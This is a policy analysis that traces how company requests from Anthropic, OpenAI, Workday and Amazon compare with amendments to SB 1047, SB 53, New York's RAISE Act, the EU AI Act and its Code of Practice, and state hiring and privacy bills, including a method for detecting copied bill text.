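The table starts with the California Legislature's bill as introduced, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Anthropic responded to a later version, *CA SB1047*, dated 3 July. The version Newsom vetoed, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), includes the August amendments, so one column covers both the amendments and the vetoed bill.

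| Subject | Introduced, February | Amended, 3 July | Anthropic's request, 23 July | Amended in August and vetoed | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Rule out dangerous capabilities, or give "reasonable assurance" of preventing harm | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Company decides what its safety protocol contains; courts weigh its quality after a catastrophe | "Reasonable care"; courts weigh the protocol's quality | Partly |
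| Fines before any harm | For any violation | For any violation | Only for lacking or ignoring a protocol, false statements, or imminent catastrophic risk | Only for an imminent threat | More than asked |
| Court orders before any harm | Only for an imminent threat | Only for an imminent threat | Same limits as for fines | For any violation | No |
| New state body | Frontier Model Division | Division under a five-member board | Abolish the Division | Division abolished; nine-member board | Partly |
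| Certifying compliance | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Remove perjury | Signed statement, no perjury | Yes |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Yearly from 2028 | No specific request | Yearly from 2026, under binding rules | Not applicable |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | No |
| Whistleblowers | Reports of violations | Also reports of dangers that break no law | Only reports about the protocol | As in July | No |
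| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Required | Delete | Required | No |
| Public price lists | Required | Required | Delete | Deleted | Yes |

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the company's own version. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. According to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*, Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry.

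### Enforcement before harm

Anthropic objected most to what it called pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to fine a developer for inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. The company argued that this suited industries with settled best practices, but that AI developers were still discovering theirs, so officials might enforce the wrong precautions. Its own executives had spent months drafting its safety policy, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities.

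Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. A developer would design and publish its own safety protocol, and the state would punish it for lying about the protocol or ignoring it. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic argued in its letter that a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using its laptop to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help, so the developer should have a duty to look for such uses.

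The amendments restricted fines more than Anthropic had asked. Both the July bill and the vetoed one set the maximum at 10 percent of the cost of a model's training computation, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. If that computation cost $200 million, the maximums would be $20 million and $60 million. Under the July bill, a developer could have been fined this way for an inadequate protocol alone. The vetoed bill allowed these fines only if the violation also injured someone, involved damage to or theft of property, or posed an imminent threat. A company that lied about its protocol without causing harm could have escaped the fine, although Anthropic had wanted the state to police such dishonesty.

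The power to seek court orders, by contrast, expanded. The July bill let a court order a model changed, shut down or deleted only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The vetoed bill let the Attorney General seek an injunction for any violation. Its text does not support Silicon Republic's report that the state could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, an idea the outlet credited to Anthropic. Anthropic complained to Newsom that the power to seek injunctions before harm was "still a vector for overreach".

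Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* described the amended bill as having "a little less teeth". That is a fair description of the fines. A company that neglected its duties without hurting anyone would at worst have faced a court order to comply and perhaps to pay the state's legal costs. But unlike a fine, an injunction can stop a dangerous release, so the amendments may have given the Attorney General more power to prevent catastrophes than they took away.

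### From assurance to care

The July bill required a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill specified that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists a change from that standard to "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law.

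The August change weakened the developer's duty but made it more workable. If a developer had used the best available test for whether its model could help make a biological weapon, and the test had missed a real danger, the state could have argued under the July wording that such a weak test never gave reasonable assurance. Under the August wording, the developer could have replied that no careful company had a better one. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* predicted "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment", because courts have applied the care standard for centuries.

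The vetoed bill required courts to consider how good a developer's protocol was compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. This could have helped a developer if the whole industry had weak protocols. But the comparison was "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could still have found that every company was careless.

### The agency and the auditors

Anthropic wanted the proposed Frontier Model Division removed from the bill because it would have broad, vague powers and no experience building frontier models. The company also feared that a division with a political agenda could harm start-ups and independent developers. The August amendments removed the Division but gave some of its work to the state's existing Government Operations Agency, which would have published non-binding safety guidance and written binding rules for auditors.

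Legislators also strengthened the board that had to approve those rules. It grew from five members to nine, with places for experts in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity. Members could not have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. Abolishing the Division therefore weakened the bill less than it appeared to, but splitting the work among an agency, a board and private auditors made the system harder to follow.

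Anthropic told Newsom it worried that binding audit rules could indirectly become safety standards, because auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including the duty of reasonable care. It accepted that a well-run system could produce a good auditing profession. The bill required developers to hire an auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

Anthropic also proposed letting the agency raise the threshold for covered models, but proposed no power to lower it. The vetoed bill allowed the agency to move the computation threshold in either direction, but kept the minimum training cost of $100 million. In 2026 the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, an independent draft, wrote the same upward-only rule Anthropic had asked for in 2024, so a one-way threshold is not a reliable sign of company drafting.

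Trade associations have raised similar objections to outside checks in later bills. NetChoice, for example, complained about trade secrets in the 2026 federal draft. SB 1047 had largely dealt with that problem, because developers could remove trade secrets from the published audit report and the Attorney General's copy was exempt from public records requests. The associations' arguments about cost and the shortage of qualified auditors are stronger. The shortage would have been more serious once legislators moved the first audits from 2028 to 2026.

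### Amendments that fixed problems

Some of Anthropic's requests made the bill work better without weakening it much. The July version required a developer to assess a model before "using" it, which Anthropic called a potential catch-22 because assessing a model means using it. The vetoed bill exempted use for training and reasonable evaluation. In fixing this, legislators also extended the ban on unreasonably risky models beyond commercial and public use to most internal use.

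Another problem was that the protocol, written before training began, had to describe tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Anthropic pointed out that a training run can last months and that developers improve their tests along the way. The vetoed bill instead required developers to record in the same detail the tests they had run, so outsiders with access to the records could still have checked the work.

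At Anthropic's request, legislators also replaced confidential filings to the Division with a published protocol, from which developers could remove sensitive details. The public would have learned more as a result. Removing the rules on price lists barely reduced the bill's safety value, because those rules had little to do with catastrophic risk.

The amendments also protected smaller firms that adapt other companies' models. Anthropic suggested that a firm should take on a developer's duties only if it spent at least $10 million, or 10 percent of the original model's cost if that was more, on *fine-tuning* (training an existing model further on new data). The vetoed bill used the $10 million figure without the percentage. According to the amendments overview, no agency could lower the amount, so smaller projects would never have had obligations under the bill.

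### Opposition after the amendments

Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, reported that OpenAI and several politicians still opposed the amended bill when the Assembly passed it. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had written to Wiener on 2 August, before the amendments, that the bill would "hinder innovation and investment" and weaken America's lead in technology. The investor thought regulation of this kind was a mistake, so rewriting a clause could not satisfy it.

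In a letter of 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the added flexibility and clarity but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". A legislator who softened the bill might have been trying to satisfy these members of Congress rather than a company.

Newsom's reasons for the veto had little to do with the clauses that Anthropic and Wiener had negotiated. He objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Anthropic, by contrast, had wanted a threshold that could rise and cover fewer models. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also defines frontier models by computation and keeps its main duties for large companies, so either his view had changed or scope was not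 his decisive objection.

### Refused requests that returned in SB 53

SB 53, which legislators passed in 2025, matches several requests they had refused in 2024. It gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, the deadline Anthropic had proposed. It protects only whistleblowers with safety responsibilities, requires no checks on cloud customers and excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. It also lacks SB 1047's open-ended category of "other grave harms", which Anthropic had called vague.

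However, SB 53 leaves out the other half of Anthropic's offer, which was liability for catastrophes. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic presented that liability as the core of its proposal and the reason the state could safely leave precautions to companies. In August, it warned Newsom that transparency alone might let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 adds fines for large developers that break their own frameworks, but it adds no liability for harm that results from a weak framework.

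Anthropic endorsed SB 53, praising its disclosure rules and contrasting them with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The company had described SB 1047 less harshly to Newsom in 2024, when it called the amended bill's protocols "flexible" and said their details were up to each developer. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, did prescribe some things, including a means of shutting models down.

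In the same letter to Newsom, Anthropic suggested that prescriptive rules could make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established. But the company's federal draft, which leaked just over two years later, would not have let the Commerce Department write such rules even after best practices had matured.

### The RAISE Act before and after signature

Gluck made two charts for the Future of Privacy Forum comparing New York's RAISE Act with SB 53. The first covers the act as the legislature passed it in June 2025, and the second covers it as Hochul signed it in December, with agreed amendments. Together they show what changed in the New York act.

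| Subject | As passed, June 2025 | As signed and amended | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | Weaker |
| Safeguards | Developer must put appropriate safeguards in place | Developer must publish and follow its own framework | Weaker but clearer |
| Risks from internal use | No specific duty | Framework must cover them | Stronger |
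| Report on each new model | None | Required | Stronger |
| Misuse by another person | Counts only if a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions | No such condition | Stronger |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | Stronger |
| What counts as an incident | Includes unrequested behaviour and failed controls that show increased risk | SB 53's definition, mostly limited to actual harm | Weaker |
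| Registration | None | Every two years, with details of ownership | Stronger |

The most important provision removed was the ban on dangerous releases. Gluck calls it "strict liability", but it governed whether a developer could release a model, not who would pay for harm. The June bill would have let the state challenge a release even if the developer had followed its own protocol. Under the signed law, a developer with a lenient framework can release a dangerous model and still comply fully.

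The ban was narrower than it looked, however. Its "probable consequence" condition excluded most harm that another person might do with a model, so the ban applied mainly to models that might cause a catastrophe by acting alone. The bill also did not define an unreasonable risk, and a developer might have learned what the phrase meant only by losing in court. Legislators could have kept the ban and had an agency define the term. Removing the ban made the law easier to follow mainly because it reduced what developers had to do.

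The signed law caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the legislature's version. The lower amounts are a small deterrent for a company with billions in revenue, although the Attorney General can also seek an injunction.

The 72-hour deadline is unchanged but less strict in effect, because fewer events now trigger it. Gluck writes in the January chart that New York still requires "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk. That phrase appears to be left over from the October chart, since the same row lists the two states' incident definitions as identical.

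New York also gained duties that California lacks. Large developers must register with the Department of Financial Services, name anyone who has held at least 5 percent of a privately owned developer in the past five years, and pay a share of the programme's costs. The penalty for operating without a current registration is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a frontier laboratory, and the department's power to make rules matters far more.

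### Tracing a change to a request

Some of the August 2024 changes probably came from Anthropic. Wiener named the company when he explained the amendments, and the $10 million figure for fine-tuning appears in both its letter and the bill. Anthropic had also asked for the price-list section to be deleted, citing it by number.

Other apparent successes look weaker when the comparison includes the February bill as well as the July and August versions. The February bill already listed the quality of a developer's protocol among the factors for model jury instructions. Anthropic later asked that courts consider that quality. The August amendments strengthened the existing idea by making the factors part of the statute, so the vetoed bill directed courts to consider them.

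Legislators had also been changing the bill themselves before Anthropic's letter. A June 2024 analysis by the California State Assembly describes amendments that placed the Division in the Government Operations Agency and required outside audits. By July, the bill had dropped the demanding test in its February version, under which a developer could avoid most duties only if it could reasonably rule out that its model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability.

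The perjury clause had several opponents. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, had promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail under the bill. Brookings counts this among the misrepresentations of the bill. Removing the clause would have addressed Anthropic's objection and also taken away a popular argument against the bill. Wiener could have removed it for either reason without thinking it was bad policy.

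Similar wording is poor evidence of company influence on its own. Anthropic wrote to Newsom in August that strategies for reducing risk were "in a state of rapid evolution", and he described them as "rapidly evolving" in his veto message a month later. He may have taken the phrase from the letter, but people on every side of AI policy say much the same thing.

In New York, Gluck attributes the closer match with California to Hochul's amendments, but that doesn't show who first suggested using SB 53's wording. Companies and regulators who wanted to compare reports both had an interest in one set of definitions for both states. SB 53 was also an independent draft, and business groups had opposed it, so Hochul replaced one independent text with another, milder one. Lobbying for lighter rules would explain the removal of the release ban and the smaller fines, but is unlikely to explain the registration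 fees and the new rulemaking power.

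## European rules before and after industry comment

In the European Union, officials or appointed experts usually write the text and companies comment on it. The drafters sometimes publish their reasons for a change, which makes the companies' influence easier to trace than it was for SB 1047.

### OpenAI and the high-risk category

The AI Act puts strict duties on *high-risk* uses of AI, such as deciding whom to hire or admit to a school. In 2022, EU legislators were debating whether general-purpose systems, which can serve many such uses, should count as high-risk. OpenAI (2022) sent officials a white paper with its suggested wording.

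Under a French proposal, a provider could avoid the high-risk duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its instructions. It would lose this exemption if it had "sufficient reasons to consider" that people might misuse the system. OpenAI objected that this rewarded companies for not looking for misuse. It suggested exempting providers that forbade high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it. The objection was sound, but OpenAI said it already took such precautions, so its proposed wording would probably have exempted GPT-3.

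The Act adopted in 2024 gave general-purpose models a separate chapter, with extra duties for the most capable ones, rather than using either version. A business that adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on the high-risk duties itself.

OpenAI's other requests had mixed results. It wanted disclosure rules for AI-generated content instead of high-risk status, and the Act takes that approach. It also wanted the hiring and education categories limited to systems with a material effect on people's opportunities. The Act keeps broad categories but exempts some systems that do not materially influence decisions. OpenAI also requested an exemption for safety updates, but the Act has no general one.

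TIME obtained documents on OpenAI's contacts with officials through freedom of information requests. It reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act (reprinted in part by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2023). Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* concluded that the lobbying had succeeded. Both described the European Parliament's June 2023 version, not the final Act. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*.

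The documents show that OpenAI had access to officials, but not that the company caused the changes. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) says that ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators in 2023. Legislators might have rewritten rules designed for GPT-3 even without OpenAI's involvement.

### How experts drafted the Code of Practice

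The Act describes the duties for general-purpose models only briefly, so the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write a Code of Practice explaining how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, and the Commission arranged workshops for model providers, member states and civil society, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

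The table compares the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) with the final text. The final safety rules, which apply only to models with systemic risk, are in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), an online copy of the official chapter.

| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
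|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Required | Only if the model might add new risk or the company lacks expertise | Required, with two exemptions |
| Risks every signatory must assess | Six, including discrimination | Five, including discrimination | Four, without discrimination |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents and near misses; no fixed deadline | Serious incidents; near misses encouraged | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days |
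| Safety report on a new model | To officials before release | To officials by release | To officials by release, or in some cases up to 15 business days later |
| Publication of that report | Yes, with redactions | Yes, or a similar document | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| Copyright checks on datasets from others | Before signing a contract | Also for some public datasets | No specific duty |

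The second draft is especially useful evidence because the experts added boxes explaining their changes, and several of these mention objections from model providers.

### Outside evaluation

Providers told the experts that there were still few qualified evaluators and that compulsory evaluation could be onerous and might turn into a system of government approval. Other respondents wanted compulsory testing before release. The experts compromised by requiring outside evaluation only in certain cases. They also made clear that a company could reject an evaluator's recommendations.

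The third draft, published in March 2025, still contained broad exemptions. WITNESS (2025), a human rights group, criticised it for letting companies rely on their own expertise or on assessments of "similarly safe" models. Slaughter and May (2025) reported that technology industry bodies wanted the opposite change and called the external assessments "burdensome".

The final text moved towards the position of industry's critics. It requires outside evaluation by default and no longer exempts companies for having their own expertise. Technology's Legal Edge notes earlier discussions about removing the requirement altogether. *Position Statement*, from the think tank interface, had proposed exempting a company only if it could not find a qualified assessor in a four-week search. The final text has a similar exemption and gives a public call lasting 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example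 of an adequate search. The experts may have taken the idea from interface, though their second draft already allowed for failed searches.

Companies kept the exemption for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted one. A cheaper version of an existing model could qualify if it scored no higher on relevant tests and its safeguards were no weaker, but a much more capable model could not. A weakness is that a company can use a model released before the Code as the reference, even if that model never went through the Code's full assessment. The company must still have no reasonable grounds to think the older model's risks are unacceptable.

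The Code also requires companies to give some independent evaluators free access after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Companies normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The voluntary frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed included no promise of this freedom to publish.

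### The list of systemic risks

The first draft listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The second draft had one fewer category only because the experts moved automated research into the category for loss of human oversight. The later removal of discrimination did reduce the range of risks covered.

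The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that the experts read the Act too narrowly by counting only risks that arise strictly from the most advanced capabilities. The Act gives some support to the experts' narrow reading, because it defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. But the Act's preamble cites international work that treats harmful bias and discrimination as risks of general-purpose models, so the experts had grounds to keep discrimination on the list.

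Company practice probably influenced the list as well. In the second draft, the experts considered whether providers could assess a risk and whether providers or researchers had already begun to do so. In a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), civil society groups pointed out that the experts cited the voluntary frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind when explaining the safety section. Risks that companies had chosen to study were therefore easier to include. The groups complained that leaving out other risks misled providers about their duties.

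Hugging Face, itself a company, also disliked the list, so this was not simply a dispute between companies and civil society. It warned in *EU AI Act* (2024) that the chosen categories would take resources away from risks with better recent evidence behind them.

The final text requires signatories to consider other risks, including discrimination, privacy and environmental harm, when they look for systemic risks. A company whose model ranked job applicants unfairly would have to consider that risk, but it could then decide that the risk was not specific to advanced capabilities and stop assessing it under the Code. It could not dismiss any of the four listed risks on those grounds.

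### Incidents and safety reports

The experts made reporting near misses optional in the second draft after noticing that the first treated them inconsistently. In explaining the change, they described respondents as positive about incident reporting and mentioned no company objection, so the change is poor evidence of lobbying.

Under the final text, a company must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten. It has 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is hurt, so the text, unlike SB 53, would probably have covered the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

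Company influence is much clearer in the rules on safety reports. Providers feared that sending officials a report before release would suggest they needed approval, so the experts made the report due at release instead. Providers also said publishing full reports was too burdensome, and the experts let them publish shorter documents. CAIDP (2025), a policy group that took part in the drafting, warned that the third draft moved further from the Act's spirit on transparency.

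The final text lets a company send officials the full report after a short delay, but only if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report at once. A company has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. SB 53 puts no such condition on publishing safety frameworks or transparency reports. The European public may therefore receive less detail than the Californian public, even though European officials receive more than Californian ones.

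### Copyright

The copyright rules became stricter, then weaker. In the first draft, the experts only encouraged companies to accept complaints from copyright owners. The second draft made this a commitment for larger companies and required a public summary of each company's copyright policy. LexisNexis' *EU GPAI Code* (2025) reported that the third draft diluted the copyright duties and that technology industry bodies still objected to them.

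The final version of the Code encourages companies to publish the summary but does not require it. It also drops the specific duty to check whether datasets obtained from others were collected against copyright owners' wishes, though copyright law still applies. Companies must still accept complaints and obey *robots.txt*, a file in which a website's owner states what automated programs may copy.

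The timing of these last changes is consistent with industry influence. But the experts had to fit the Code to existing copyright law, and they published no explanation attributing the changes to a company.

### Who signed

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, but the Act still applies to it.

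xAI's choice is revealing because CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the safety chapter far more demanding than current industry practice. xAI accepted that chapter and rejected the two that deal with documentation and copyright. Catastrophic risk may be an easier subject for companies to accept rules on than the data they use to build their products.

### The Digital Omnibus

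In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, called for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main duties. The Commission ruled out a pause, but in November it proposed delaying the high-risk rules in its Digital Omnibus package.

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start of duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. Companies got delays of 16 and 12 months instead of the two years they wanted. The duties for general-purpose models, which they had also wanted paused, had already started in August 2025.

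The Commission's main justification was that the technical standards companies needed were late. This is a good reason for some delay, since a small manufacturer can hardly design a product around an unfinished standard. But companies had made the same argument, so it is unclear from the amendment alone whether lobbying or the missing standards mattered more. The amendment also banned AI apps that create fake nude images of real people, so it was not purely a concession to industry.

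### The Code beside American company drafts

The Code goes further than the American company drafts. A signatory may continue developing or releasing a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable under its own criteria. OpenAI's federal blueprint would have companies only explain why the remaining risks are appropriately managed. The Code also gives officials an unredacted safety report on each covered model, with an exception only for national security. Anthropic's draft bill requires evaluators to warn the government only about imminent risks. The AI Act lets the Commission order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, while Anthropic's bill would require officials to persuade a judge first.

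The texts are similar in other ways. A signatory sets its own danger thresholds, subject to some requirements, and usually chooses its own evaluator. It must explain that choice, and the evaluator must be financially independent of the signatory but does not need a government licence. On this point the Code is closer to Anthropic's bill than to the FRONTIER Act.

Independent authorship explains only part of the differences. The experts worked from a law that already required evaluations, incident reports and security, while Anthropic and OpenAI proposed federal rules where none existed. The experts also needed companies to sign, which gave them a reason to compromise that legislators do not have.

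The experts who wrote the safety chapter agreed with companies on one point about scope. In a statement published with the final text, they warned that the Act's compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, although they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They urged the Commission to consider updating the threshold so that the rules would apply only to the most advanced models.

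## Company templates for hiring, privacy and children's chatbots

Companies have also written rules for software that screens job applicants, for consumer data and for children's chatbots. The typical victim in these areas is one person with an ordinary complaint, such as an unfair rejection, so the question of who may sue is a larger part of the dispute than it is for frontier models, where a law about catastrophes can work without letting individuals sue.

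### Workday's hiring bill

Nearly one in four US job applications passes through Workday's personnel software, according to a presentation to state legislators by the company's Laufer (2024). In March 2024, The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* reported that legislators in several states had received a confidential model bill from Workday. Similar language had appeared that January and February in bills in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington.

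The evidence of Workday's involvement varies by state. Connecticut senator James Maroney said he considered the company's ideas after its executives sent him the model bill. Washington representative Clyde Shavers said he had worked on his bill with Workday and other technology companies. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced her bill in a press release that quoted a Workday executive as "pleased to have contributed to its development". Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island.

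Critics objected most to the template's definition of a covered tool. The rules applied only to a tool "specifically developed and marketed to, or specifically modified to be the controlling factor" in an important decision. Suppose an employer receives 500 applications, and a recruiter reads only the 20 that software ranks highest. The employer could say that the recruiter made the decision, although nobody read the other 480 applications. The wording also makes coverage depend on how the vendor designed and sold the tool. If the vendor marketed it as an aid to recruiters, an employer who followed every score might still be exempt.

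Workday defended the distinction by arguing that an informed person who uses AI's suggestions remains accountable for the decision. Some such limit is reasonable, since few people would want a full assessment of every spreadsheet that sorts applicants by date. But under the template, the employer would decide whether its own tool was covered. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told The Record that an employer who claimed the exemption would not even have to tell workers about the tool. Rejected applicants might therefore never know that the employer had claimed an exemption they could dispute.

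California's legislature used a different test in SB 947, a 2026 bill on discipline and dismissal. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains that employers could not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they relied primarily on one, a person would have to corroborate the result. Employers would also have to notify the worker and, on request, describe the data they had used. This test depends on what the employer does, so it applies however the vendor markets the system. Its weakness is that a manager could corroborate a dismissal in a few seconds. In mid-September the bill was awaiting Governor Newsom's decision.

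The template required impact assessments instead of independent audits. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that the company using or selling the tool could write the assessment itself. Workday called such assessments a "tried and tested tool" and noted that two state agencies would oversee compliance with the California bill. Critics answered that public agencies lack the staff, and often the expertise, to check every workplace. Self-assessment can still be useful because it makes a company look for problems and leaves a record, though an employer with a biased tool has an incentive not to look thoroughly.

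The template also gave workers no right to sue, according to Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The omission left claims under existing discrimination law in place. Derek Mobley, for example, was already suing Workday, saying that employers using its software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday called the case meritless. But if an employer broke the template's new rules, for example by skipping an assessment, workers would have had to rely on the state to enforce them. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Government's *State Efforts to Regulate AI Hiring Pivot After Trump Pushback* argued that transparency accomplishes little for someone who loses a job and has "no recourse".

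Workday did not keep control of the bills it had influenced. Pluribus News reported that the company changed its position on Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930 from "endorse" to "support if amended" after amendments to the bill. Opponents still warn legislators about the template. *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026), a guide from the Communications Workers of America trade union, lists the "Workday Bills" under bad legislation.

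### How software detects copied bills

Reporters found the similarities to Workday's template by comparing a handful of bills. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues at Brown University and the ACLU did the same for 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2025).

Their software divides each text into sentences and ignores any shorter than ten words. For each sentence in the template, it looks for the most similar passage in a bill by counting the characters someone would have to insert or delete to turn one into the other. A score of 100 percent means the two are identical, and 80 percent or more counts as a match. A bill is "highly similar" if at least ten of the template's sentences have a match.

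Pham and colleagues tested three templates: Workday's, the Online Civil Rights Act from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group of state legislators and businesses.

| Template | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where legislators introduced them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Six states |
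| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress (5) and four states |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Four states |

More bills resembled the civil rights template than Workday's, so legislators do not borrow only from companies. One of them, the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, follows the Lawyers' Committee's text almost sentence by sentence but omits the part on data security. The ACLU endorsed that bill, so copying can spread rules that civil rights groups want. The endorsement also means that the ACLU had a stake in the subject it was measuring.

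The numbers are small, at most 25 bills out of 1,804. The fall in Workday-like bills from five to one is partly due to the short final period, although bills like the Lawyers' Committee's rose over the same months. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition to Workday's template may have contributed to the fall.

A fixed threshold of ten sentences also treats the templates unequally. Pham and colleagues describe it as stricter for the Lawyers' Committee's longer bill, but that bill could just as well reach it more easily, because a longer template has more sentences that might match by chance.

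The method can miss the most important copying, because a legislator can copy one decisive definition and write everything else independently. Maroney's Connecticut bill did not reach the threshold, although he had received Workday's template and The Record found that key language in his bill matched it nearly word for word. The software also used only the latest version of each bill, and Maroney was still revising his in March 2024, so some copied text may have disappeared. The search did find an Oklahoma bill that The Record had not listed.

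Sentences with similar wording can also differ greatly in meaning. If a legislator changed "the controlling factor" to "a minor factor" in Workday's definition, the sentence would still score roughly 90 percent because most of its characters would stay the same, but the rule would cover far more employers. Someone therefore has to read the matching sentences before deciding whether a bill is weak or strong.

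The software also cannot show who wrote a passage first. Three bills from 2023 resemble Workday's template, but Pham and colleagues do not know when the company began sharing it. Workday may have influenced those bills or taken its wording from them. Four bills from 2023 also resemble the civil rights template, which the Lawyers' Committee did not release until December of that year. Two similar bills may also share an earlier source, or one legislator may have copied another without any contact with the company. This could explain the Illinois and Rhode Island bills if Workday's denial is accurate.

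### Amazon and Virginia's privacy law

To identify who wrote a bill, researchers need evidence from outside its text, such as emails, drafts or a legislator's admission. For example, Dastin, Kirkham and Kalra reported in *The Amazon lobbyists who kill US consumer privacy protections*, a Reuters investigation, that Amazon itself had drafted the bill for Virginia's 2021 consumer privacy law. They drew on evidence including confidential documents in which Amazon's staff described their lobbying successes.

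Amazon had also increased its political donations in Virginia tenfold, over four years according to one published version of the investigation and five according to Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections*. The donations may have helped Amazon get legislators to listen, but their timing alone cannot show that legislators would otherwise have passed a stricter law.

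Virginia's law, as passed, generally requires a company to get consent in advance only for sensitive data, such as a health diagnosis or a person's precise location. For other data, people have to opt out of its sale or its use in targeted advertising. Someone whose data is held by 50 companies may have to contact all 50, whereas an opt-in rule would protect them by default. The law exempts non-profits, universities, and many banks and health providers that federal privacy laws already cover. Only the state Attorney General can enforce it, so individuals cannot sue under it.

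The Virginia framework spread quickly. The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* examined legislation, testimony and lobbying records in more than 20 states and found 14 with privacy bills based on the same framework or on weaker ones. Experts told The Markup that technology companies wanted to pass mild laws before states could adopt stronger ones. Unlike federal preemption, a mild law in Virginia does not stop another state from passing a strict one. But it gives busy legislators a finished text to copy, and once they have passed a privacy law, they may feel less pressure to revisit the subject.

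Amazon also weakened bills that others had written. In Washington state, it won so many exemptions and changes to a 2017 bill on biometric data, such as face scans, that the resulting law had "little, if any" impact, Reuters found. In California, it stopped proposed limits on the collection and sharing of voice recordings from household devices. Across 25 states, Reuters counted more than three dozen bills whose privacy protections Amazon had killed or undermined.

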